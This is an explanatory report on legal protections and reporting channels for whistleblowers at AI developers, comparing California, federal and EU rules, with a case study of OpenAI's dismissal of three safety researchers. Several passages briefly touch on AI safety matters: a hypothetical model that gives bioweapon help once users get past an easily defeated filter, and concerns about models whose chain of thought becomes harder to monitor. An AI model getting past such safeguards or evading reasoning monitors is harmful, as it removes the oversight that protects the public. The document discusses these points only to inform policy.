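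The bill would protect "covered individuals", meaning current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer could not dismiss, threaten, blacklist or harass them for reporting, or discriminate against them in their terms of "post-employment". The post-employment protection could help someone whose former company tries to take back her shares. She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, or internally to a supervisor or someone with authority to act. As in California, her report would have to rest on a reasonable belief.

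The definition of an employer limits this coverage because it includes only someone who "pays any compensation" to the individual in exchange for work. An unpaid adviser could therefore be an insider in practice and still have no claim.

A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The burden of proof would follow an existing aviation-safety statute, which uses the same "contributing factor" and "clear and convincing" tests as California. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

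Under the bill, a whistleblower could not sue more than six years after the retaliation or more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the important facts, and in no case after ten years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, read this as setting the deadline at whichever of the first two limits ends later. The bill does not contain that wording, but the ten-year limit would have no purpose if the earlier one applied. Before suing, a whistleblower would have to complain to the Department of Labor, and the aviation statute whose procedure the bill borrows allows only 90 days for that.

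The bill would also bar any contract, company policy or condition of employment from waiving or altering these rights, and a company could not force a whistleblower into private arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold consider this important because OpenAI's promise not to enforce its restrictive exit agreements left other companies free to write similar ones. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but few people would want to risk a lawsuit.

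The bill is not law. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can stop by objecting. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

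Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley's bill may have been one of them. Readers can check this, and find out who objected, in the Congressional Record. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

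### One release and five people

Whether whistleblower law protects a person depends heavily on their job, as a hypothetical release shows. A large frontier developer tests a new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon once a user gets past a filter, which the testers think is easy to defeat. The company's framework allows the chief executive to accept the remaining risk, and she approves the release.

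In the first version of the case, the company followed its framework and described the tests accurately, so it broke no American law. In the second, its transparency report falsely states that no tester got past the filter, which violates SB 53. In both versions, five people have seen the results and report them to California's attorney general. For the European column, the same events take place in an EU country, and the five people report to the competent authority there.

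| Who reports | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's special protection | EU directive | S.1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Only if the report was false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product engineer | Only if the report was false | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Contracted evaluator | Only if the report was false, and only against her own employer | No | Probably | Only if the developer pays her directly |
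| Unpaid council member | No | No | Yes, as a volunteer | No |
| Former employee | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The European answers are for a person who had reasonable grounds to believe that the release infringed the AI Act. The answers for the federal bill are for a person who reasonably believed that the company had not responded appropriately to the danger.

The safety researcher assessed the risk, so she is a covered employee on any sensible reading of SB 53. She is the only one of the five with clear protection in California when the company has broken no law. But SB 53, unlike section 1102.5, does not expressly cover reports that are part of someone's job. If she raised the danger only in the assessment she had to write, the company might argue that this was ordinary work rather than whistleblowing.

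The product engineer built the screen where users type their questions and saw the test results in a meeting. He probably has no responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, so he can safely report the false statement but not the danger itself. If he had built the filter, he would have a good argument that he was addressing that risk. An employee in his position should therefore look for a legal violation and, if there is one, put it first in his report.

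The evaluator works for a nonprofit that tests the model under an unpaid agreement with the developer. Section 1102.5 applies even if her employer did not commit the violation, so the nonprofit could not lawfully dismiss her for reporting the false statement. But the developer could end her access or refuse to work with the nonprofit again, and neither California statute would give her a claim against the developer. The federal bill would not help her either, because the developer does not pay her. METR's staff at Anthropic could be in this position, since METR does not accept payment for evaluations.

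The council member gives advice without pay. Neither California law nor the federal bill would protect her if the company removed her from the council or sued her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The European directive covers volunteers, so a developer's council has good reason to ask which country's law governs its members' agreements.

The former employee left after the tests but before the release, and reported the matter from her new job. The California statutes protect an "employee" without mentioning people who have left. Section 1102.5 prohibits a new employer from punishing someone for using her rights in an earlier job, but she made this report after that job had ended. Her claim would be much stronger if she had reported before she resigned. The federal bill would remove the doubt by explicitly including former employees.

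### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues support the bill and have proposed amendments that would fill several of these gaps. The most useful one, aimed at outside evaluators, would protect anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. The retaliation ban would also apply to an organisation that can influence the person's work under a contract, whether or not it pays her. The evaluator would then have a claim against the developer, and so might the council member if a signed agreement gave her access to the test results.

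Congress has had to close a similar gap before, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at companies with publicly traded shares. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also protected employees of a public company's contractors. It would be better to decide whether whistleblower law protects AI evaluators before many cases arise.

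Another amendment would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that a substantial and specific danger would be enough on its own. Gitau and colleagues argue that the present wording is new to federal whistleblower law and would give companies a ready defence. In the hypothetical case, the developer could point to its filter and the chief executive's formal decision as an appropriate response. The bill's reasonable-belief test would reduce this problem, because the researcher would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But unless the words were deleted, she would still have to guess what a court would consider appropriate.

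The bill covers violations of federal law only, but most American AI statutes are state laws. The July proposals would extend it to state AI laws, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would not also have to show a danger. They would also protect people who help a colleague report or who refuse to break the law.

Several proposed changes concern what people can lose by reporting. Engineers at Anthropic reportedly receive 44–57% of their pay as equity, and it is unsettled whether lost pay includes shares not yet fully earned. If it did not, double pay for a year out of work would come to about $480,000–$624,000, close to one year's normal pay with the shares included. One change would expressly count equity as lost pay. Another would treat it as retaliation when an employer withdraws visa support, because a foreign researcher who loses her job may also have to leave the country.

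Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation if a company acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, unless the company proves otherwise. They take this from a California law, SB 497, although the presumption is not in the text of section 1102.5. They would allow early court orders like those in SB 53, and prohibit companies from using agreements that discourage reports. The bill already makes such agreements unenforceable against a whistleblower, but an employee who believes the agreement binds her may never ask a lawyer. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar prohibition, which it can enforce without showing that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting.

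A company could owe a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, the maximum would be about $5 million, or 500 times California's penalty. A manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial danger to the public. The prison terms are harder to defend than the fine, because managers often have mixed reasons for a dismissal and might keep an incompetent employee for fear of prosecution.

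The last important proposal would protect disclosures to the public when official channels had failed, when an employee reasonably believed they would be futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), by three of the same authors, urges Congress to strengthen the bill before passing it. That is sensible for the definitions, which would be hard to fix later, but a dispute over public disclosure could lose the bill votes it needs, so its supporters could leave that proposal for another year.

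### Leaks of trade secrets

A company has little right to keep a crime secret, but if the law also protects reports about lawful conduct, a company that has broken no law may lose valuable information because one employee disagrees with its judgement about a risk. LawAI's guide warns that if a statute protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could obtain a competitor's model weights by hiring somebody who had access to them.

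Limiting who can receive protected reports answers most of this objection. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports made inside the company or to public authorities, but not reports to a competitor, a newspaper or a campaign group. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, so a competitor cannot get them through a records request. Reports could still leak if the agency's security is weak, and LawAI notes that SB 53 sets no confidentiality rules for reports to the attorney general.

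The reasonable-belief standard excludes many weak or malicious reports. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. That should cover a researcher who has evidence of failed safety tests, but not an employee who has only a grievance and a theory. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill would probably exclude highly speculative fears about the future. But the standard does not limit how much material a person takes, so someone who reasonably believes that a model is dangerous might still copy far more of the company's code than she needs to show it.

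Existing trade-secret law also leaves honest whistleblowers exposed. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law", so an employee who reports a lawful danger does not clearly qualify. Section 1102.5 does not stop a company from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal bill would protect only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company might argue that disclosing a secret without immunity was not lawful. In Europe, the directive treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the person meets its conditions and reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach.

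Congress could solve this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger that disclose only the information needed to explain it. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity for all protected disclosures. Until the law changes, an employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law should see a lawyer before she copies anything. She may only need to describe the danger and tell the agency which test results to request, without handing over code or model weights.

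## Choosing where to report, and whether to give a name

The law protects a report only if it goes to the right kind of recipient, but an insider can usually choose among several. These recipients differ in who learns her name, whether they can stop a release, and whether she will learn the outcome.

| Recipient | Who learns the reporter's identity | What the recipient can do | What the reporter hears back |
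|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, and anyone the manager tells | Fix the problem or pass it up, but rarely stop a release | Usually a quick, informal answer |
| Anonymous internal channel under SB 53 | Nobody, if the channel works and the report gives no clues | Investigate and inform officers and directors | A monthly update |
| Board | The directors, and often the company's lawyers | Question executives and, at OpenAI, reverse a decision | Nothing guaranteed |
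| Regulator or attorney general | Agency staff, or nobody if the agency accepts anonymous reports | Investigate, demand documents and sue | Varies by agency |
| Legislator | The legislator and some staff | Ask public questions, hold hearings and propose laws | Nothing guaranteed |
| Support organisation | Its staff, or a lawyer it recommends | Advise, but not change the company's decision | Advice for as long as she needs it |
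| Press | The journalist and usually an editor | Publish | The article, if there is one |

### Reporting inside the company

A manager is usually the best person to tell about an ordinary mistake. If a system card gives the wrong figure for a test, the manager may be able to correct it the same day, but he is a poor choice if he approved the figure himself.

SB 53 gives covered employees at large developers another route. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code requires the company to provide a reasonable process for anonymous reports and to send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. To update someone it cannot identify, the company needs a two-way channel, which it can also use to ask the reporter questions.

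The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Between these updates, a company could release a model before its directors learned that someone had objected. An employee with an urgent concern should therefore consider writing to the board directly, after finding out who opens its mail.

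OpenAI already had an anonymous reporting line before SB 53 required one. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for anonymous reporting processes, among other changes. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that staff could already use a 24-hour "Integrity Line", according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI insiders.

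A hotline's independence depends on who reads the reports. When AIWI reviewed OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns, it found no clear separation between the process and the company's legal department, human resources staff and executives. It also warned that the policy's promises against retaliation might be voluntary rather than legally binding. An employee should ask about both points before using a hotline, preferably in a general question that doesn't hint at a particular concern.

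### The New York portal and the EU tool

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. Anyone with relevant inside knowledge can file a complaint there anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James did not name any company under investigation.

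The portal was new when the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019) described it to clients. It required Tor, software that hides where an internet connection comes from, and gave each person a unique code for later messages about the complaint. The office could therefore ask follow-up questions without knowing who the person was. Anyone who uses the portal now should check the current instructions and avoid work devices, because Tor does not help if the employer can see the screen.

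James can sue over poor data security, hacking, fraud and other violations, and from January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act. She has less power to act on a danger that breaks no law, even if New York's whistleblower statute protects the person who reports it. In November she set up a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to the rest of her office, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Its specialists should be useful for anonymous reports, because the office may have to judge a technical claim without help from the person who made it.

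The portal also gives companies a reason to improve their own reporting channels. In response to James's alert, a legal briefing on Mondaq advised AI companies to make sure employees had a meaningful way to raise concerns internally before going outside, and to train managers not to retaliate.

The European AI Office opened a similar tool at the end of November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous.

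When the European Commission opened its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, it warned users that the law did not yet protect them from retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report. Protection would begin on 2 August 2026, according to the warning quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Anonymity was therefore the main protection the tool offered for its first eight months.

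The AI Office has a separate complaints form, which asks for the complainant's name and contact details. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* states plainly that it is not anonymous, but an engineer in a hurry could still choose this form by mistake and identify herself.

### Support organisations, legislators and the press

A support organisation is most useful before an insider commits to a course of action. AIWI directs people to free legal help, and the National Whistleblower Center offers a tool for finding an attorney. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the *Right to Warn* group without charge. Giving the details to a lawyer first is usually safer, because legal privilege normally protects that conversation but may not protect one with another adviser.

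Legislators can draw attention to a problem that no regulator has clear power to fix. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, that the company's non-disclosure agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Five senators then wrote to Sam Altman, asking him to confirm that the company would remove any terms it could use to punish employees for raising concerns. The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint, according to AIWI.

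Publicity has sometimes led AI companies to act faster than internal reports have. Andreas Kirsch, then a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, has said that in September 2026 he formally reported internally a contract term that banned staff from ever criticising the company, and that nothing changed. He and another researcher who had resigned made the term public on 21 October. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff nine days later that the company would not enforce the term against people who left. Google has since dropped the post-employment ban for new hires but has not amended existing contracts.

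OpenAI reacted even more quickly in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on its exit agreements. Within three hours of publication, the company contacted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had refused to sign one. The next day Altman announced that OpenAI would not cancel former employees' vested shares. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such pressure works partly because companies fear losing staff who conclude that their employer is in the wrong.

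Wiblin advocates for more of this pressure, and both examples concern contract terms, which a company can change cheaply. Publicity may have much less effect on a release worth billions of dollars. Going to the press also carries more legal risk for the insider, because American whistleblower statutes rarely protect disclosures to journalists.

### Why anonymity protects weakly in small teams

A secure portal hides the sender's name and internet connection, but it cannot hide what the report reveals about her.

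In an invented example, a developer's testers find that a model's safety filter failed in 14 of 50 attempts. Six people receive a memo about the result. The published system card lists four failures, and one of the six reports the difference anonymously to a regulator. When the regulator asks the company for the memo, the company has six suspects. The report also mentions that a manager told the testers to count ten of the failures as duplicates. Only two of the six heard him say this, so that detail leaves two suspects. If one of them had already objected in a meeting, management will probably blame that person, who may not be the one who reported.

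Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor, was identified after she sent a classified report to The Intercept in 2017. Government investigators found that six people had printed the document. They checked those people's work computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the news site.

A company's size does little to protect a reporter's anonymity if only a few people know the relevant fact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A report that a company of that size had trained a model in secret could have come from any of hundreds of people, but few of them would have known how the testers counted a filter's failures.

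The tester in the example could leave out the manager's instruction, but then the regulator would lose its best evidence that the false figure was deliberate. The regulator can reduce the risk by asking for ten similar memos at once, including the one it wants, although this is slower.

### What anonymity costs the recipient

An investigator who receives an anonymous report may need to know which version of a model the testers used, or whether anyone else saw the result. The EU inbox and New York's codes let the investigator ask, but the reporter must log in again to answer. A frightened reporter may never do so, and the investigator cannot tell whether she has lost her job or is no longer interested.

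Anonymous reports are also harder to corroborate. An investigator who knows the source can ask her for a formal statement, check her account against her calendar and find out which colleagues would support it. Without a name, the investigator has to approach people who may warn the company, and may unknowingly interview the source in front of her manager.

The recipient also has less reason to believe an unknown author, who could be the engineer who ran the test, a competitor or someone repeating a rumour. The best remedy is a report that the recipient can check without trusting its author. For example, the recipient can follow a suggestion to compare the filter results in the March test memo with those in the system card, whoever wrote it, but can do almost nothing with an unknown person's claim that the company is hiding bad results.

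The best-known figures on how often employers substantiate internal reports come from the annual benchmarks of NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other employers. The rate has generally been higher for named reports than for anonymous ones. Employers decide what counts as substantiated and may close a case when nobody answers their questions, so the difference does not show that anonymous reporters are less honest.

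The benchmarks also cover complaints about matters such as harassment and conflicts of interest, so they are a poor guide to reports about AI testing. A developer could provide better evidence by publishing the two rates for its own safety channel and the number of anonymous reports it closed for lack of information.

A whistleblower can often avoid the worst drawbacks of both staying anonymous and being named publicly by giving her name in confidence. A journalist who quotes an unnamed employee normally knows who she is and has checked that she works where she says she does. A lawyer can also pass a client's report to an agency and relay the agency's questions without revealing the client's name.

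A group can also speak out together with only some members giving their names. Seven of the *Right to Warn* signatories gave theirs, and the other six, including four who still worked at OpenAI, did not. The named signatories answered journalists' questions and made it more credible that the others were insiders.

### Thirty known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people report and what happens to them afterwards. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. For each case, they spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and other sources, and recorded up to 58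 facts.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. At least ten also seemed to hold a grudge, and eight had a financial motive. Because whistleblowers have a reason to claim good intentions, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing but stayed silent. This makes the finding more believable, though it still depends on judging motives from published sources.

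Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the small number with financial motives does not show that money is unimportant. Money might have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

Only four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but Winner and the army analyst Chelsea Manning were later exposed. Beri and Baker suggest that so few sought it partly because stress can impair people's decisions, and partly because of how they chose the sample. Someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous and appear on a list. The 13% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how many whistleblowers want anonymity.

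Some people may also have good reason to give their names. If everyone knows who made a report, a later dismissal looks more suspicious, and that may deter the employer. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the sample suffered retaliation (the range allows for three unclear cases), but too few were anonymous to show whether being named reduces the risk.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually did. Beri and Baker found a similar shift towards outside reporting in earlier research that did not rely on famous cases, which makes this result more reliable. An employee who starts with her manager should therefore keep a dated note of what she reported and how he replied, in case she later needs to report the concern elsewhere. She should not copy confidential files to make it.

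The sample's largest gap is that it includes only reports that succeeded. People whose warnings had no effect, and people who saw wrongdoing but kept quiet, rarely appear in public records. In at least 12 cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report. The same doubt may have kept many others from reporting, but their number can't be estimated from this sample.

### Interviews of equal length

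An investigator can make a whistleblower less conspicuous by talking to everyone. Baker and colleagues propose this for countries checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement, because a government might watch its researchers closely enough to block ordinary secure messages.

Under this proposal, a developer would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control, perhaps an office near the developer's own. Each employee would meet the inspectors alone for the same length of time, so that an unusually long meeting wouldn't show the company whom to suspect. An employee with nothing to report could answer a few routine questions, while a colleague could use her meeting to describe a falsified test.

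The inspectors could also show employees some of the company's confidential claims about their work and ask whether those claims are true. This would help employees who had seen something wrong but did not know that the company had told the inspectors otherwise. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on the questions and on what employees may disclose. Staff could then tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for anything else.

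A domestic regulator or outside reviewer could use a simpler version. Interviewing all 287 of GPT-4's listed contributors for half an hour each would take one interviewer about 18 eight-hour days, but interviewing only the people who tested the model would be much quicker. Each session has to be long enough for someone to explain a complicated problem. If an interviewer needs more time with one person, the safest solution is to interview the whole group again.

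Companies could leave inconvenient people off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest checking it against publications and social media, and point out that anyone the company did send could reveal who was missing. They are still unsure how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because a company might involve only a few loyal employees in a violation.

Equal interviews also hide only who spoke, so a detail known to two people would still leave two suspects.

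### Paying people who report

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Baker and colleagues put its 2023 awards at $600 million, which implies at least $2 billion in penalties. A whistleblower can claim an award anonymously, but only through a lawyer, and she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her.

These sums do not show how many people would have reported without a reward. Experiments provide more direct evidence, and Beri and Baker cite a review that found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers at least the percentages the SEC pays, because someone who reports a leading developer may give up a very well-paid career.

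Rewards also attract many useless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. These figures make the tips look less useful than they are, because awards often relate to tips from earlier years and two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips. But critics quoted by Beri and Baker say only 30 to 50 people sort the tips. The National Whistleblower Center supports the SEC programme but is campaigning against what it calls "crippling delays".

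Beri and Baker worry less about the number of false reports than about how often they succeed. If a regulator regularly fined innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because obeying it would no longer protect them. Baker and colleagues would pay whistleblowers only when investigators could confirm an allegation independently. That rule is sensible, but checking a claim about a dangerous model requires scarce specialists, so a reward programme for AI would need more money for investigators as well as for whistleblowers.

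Another objection is that payment might weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, though experiments on this have had conflicting results. A reward based on the size of the penalty could also tempt someone to wait while the violation grows. For example, someone who knows that an AI model is dangerous might not report it until after its release. A legislature could reduce that temptation by paying a larger share of the penalty for an early report.

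New York's City Council is considering a reward of its own, which it examined at a hearing on AI risk in October 2026. Any member of the public could apparently claim it, although the Indian Express describes it as a share of fines for whistleblowers. A person whose complaint led the city to recover money could receive 25% of it, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Opening the reward to everyone could bring in useful complaints from customers, but also many from people with no inside knowledge.

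The rewards would probably be too small to influence an engineer at a frontier developer. Another bill in the package sets penalties of up to $25,000 for each instance of selling or deploying an AI model without outside validation and a way for a human to shut it down. A reward of a quarter of one penalty would be $6,250, although a company could owe many penalties. California has no comparable reward, but a reward of 10–30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000–$300,000 per violation, well below the reported median annual pay of engineers at Anthropic.

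The United Kingdom is also considering payments to corporate whistleblowers, in a consultation that closes on 8 January 2027. The government may also require employers to take reasonable steps to follow up on reports, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). That duty could matter more to many AI employees than a reward, since not trusting anyone to act was about as common among the 30 whistleblowers as fearing retaliation.

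The SEC's and the City Council's formulas award a share of a penalty, so they would also pay nothing to an engineer who reports that a model is dangerous if the company has followed every rule. A legislature that wanted such reports could offer a fixed payment when the information led a regulator or the company to add a safeguard or delay a release.

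## Judging whether a dismissal was retaliation

An employee who reports a danger under her own name depends on her employer not to retaliate. If the company later dismisses her, it will almost always give a reason other than her report. That reason may be true, because people who report dangers sometimes break rules too. Statutes determine who has to prove what, but a court, a board or a journalist trying to find out why the company acted would look at much the same evidence.

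### Evidence of why a company acted

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A dismissal three days after a report is much more suspicious than one two years later. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection, and that an employer going ahead with something it was already considering is no evidence of retaliation. An investigator therefore needs to know when the company first considered dismissing the person, as well as when they reported.

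A dismissal soon after a report is weak evidence of retaliation if the manager who made the decision didn't know about the report. But the manager's ignorance doesn't always protect the company from liability. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about military service, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor acts to get someone dismissed and this leads an unbiased manager to dismiss them. At an AI developer, a security team might recommend dismissal in good faith, relying on a file supplied by the executive whom the employee had criticised.

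The company should be able to produce a written rule that was in force on the day and that the employee had received. The rule's wording also matters, because a policy that lists approved messaging apps may not make clear that using any other app is grounds for dismissal.

It is harder for outsiders to check whether a company enforces its rules consistently. They need to compare the dismissed staff with people who did the same thing but had reported nothing. If 30 people used an unapproved app and the company dismissed only the two who had opposed a release, using the app is a poor explanation for the dismissals. But if those two had also used it to send secret designs to a competitor, the other 28 are not a fair comparison because their misconduct was less serious.

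If a company changes its explanation for a dismissal, it may have decided first and looked for a reason afterwards. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court let a jury infer an unlawful motive from evidence that the employer's stated reason was false. Adding detail to the first explanation as a dispute goes on is much weaker evidence of retaliation than changing the reason.

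### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. All three were interested in keeping a model's "chain of thought" readable. This is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper on preserving it, with co-authors who included leaders from several AI companies.

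The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal story republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Neither side appears to dispute these events:

- **Summer 2026:** Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason with fewer written steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
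- **July and August:** OpenAI allowed METR to conduct a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and assigned Korbak to work with it. METR contracted Greenblatt to help. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal similar to Greenblatt's.
- **1 September:** The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.
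- **September:** OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear.
- **About a week later:** OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates this to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the news, but OpenAI may have acted slightly earlier that week.
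- **8 October:** The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leadership.
- **9 October:** OpenAI replied on X.

### What the researchers claim

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to the Financial Express. They denied being The Information's source or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. They described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said the company was developing its internal policies as it went along.

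Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

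Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. He also says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called his dismissal "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns.

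Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act when she asked them to remove it nearly a year before. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and shared it with nobody.

### What OpenAI claims

OpenAI's research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also cited a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. They agreed with the letter that models need to be kept monitorable.

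The company has since told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

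OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of giving the story to The Information. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to the publication.

### What remains unknown

Outsiders do not know:

- what sensitive information OpenAI believes each researcher mishandled, and who received it;
- which policy each of them broke, and what it said at the time;
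- who made the decision, and whether that person had received their warnings;
- whether other staff messaged evaluators on Signal, and what happened to them;
- who told The Information about Astra.

### How far the evidence goes

The timing fits both retaliation and dismissal over a leak. OpenAI dismissed Balesni within about two months of his August proposal, inside the 90-day period in which Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation. But the dismissals also came a month after the Astra story, at the end of a leak inquiry that also involved questioning other people. OpenAI appears to have opened that inquiry because of the story, which would explain the timing without any connection to safety warnings.

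The evidence that OpenAI knew of the researchers' concerns is stronger, though it doesn't show who decided to dismiss them. Balesni had posted Greenblatt's proposal where the chief scientist could see it, and OpenAI praised the three in its reply for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". Korbak had also complained internally that METR would get too little access, while Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property.

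OpenAI's case is weakest on whether the researchers broke a written rule. It calls its policies clear but has not quoted any of them, and the researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak had a legitimate reason to talk to Greenblatt during the METR inquiry, and did so on both OpenAI's own Slack and Signal. If the rules required him to use only Slack, OpenAI could show this by publishing the relevant part of its policy.

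Disappearing messages make it harder for everyone to establish the facts. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect conversations if a phone is stolen. But they also destroy evidence of whether someone shared a secret, so a company investigating a leak has reason to object to them. The deleted messages may also have been Korbak and Balesni's best proof of innocence.

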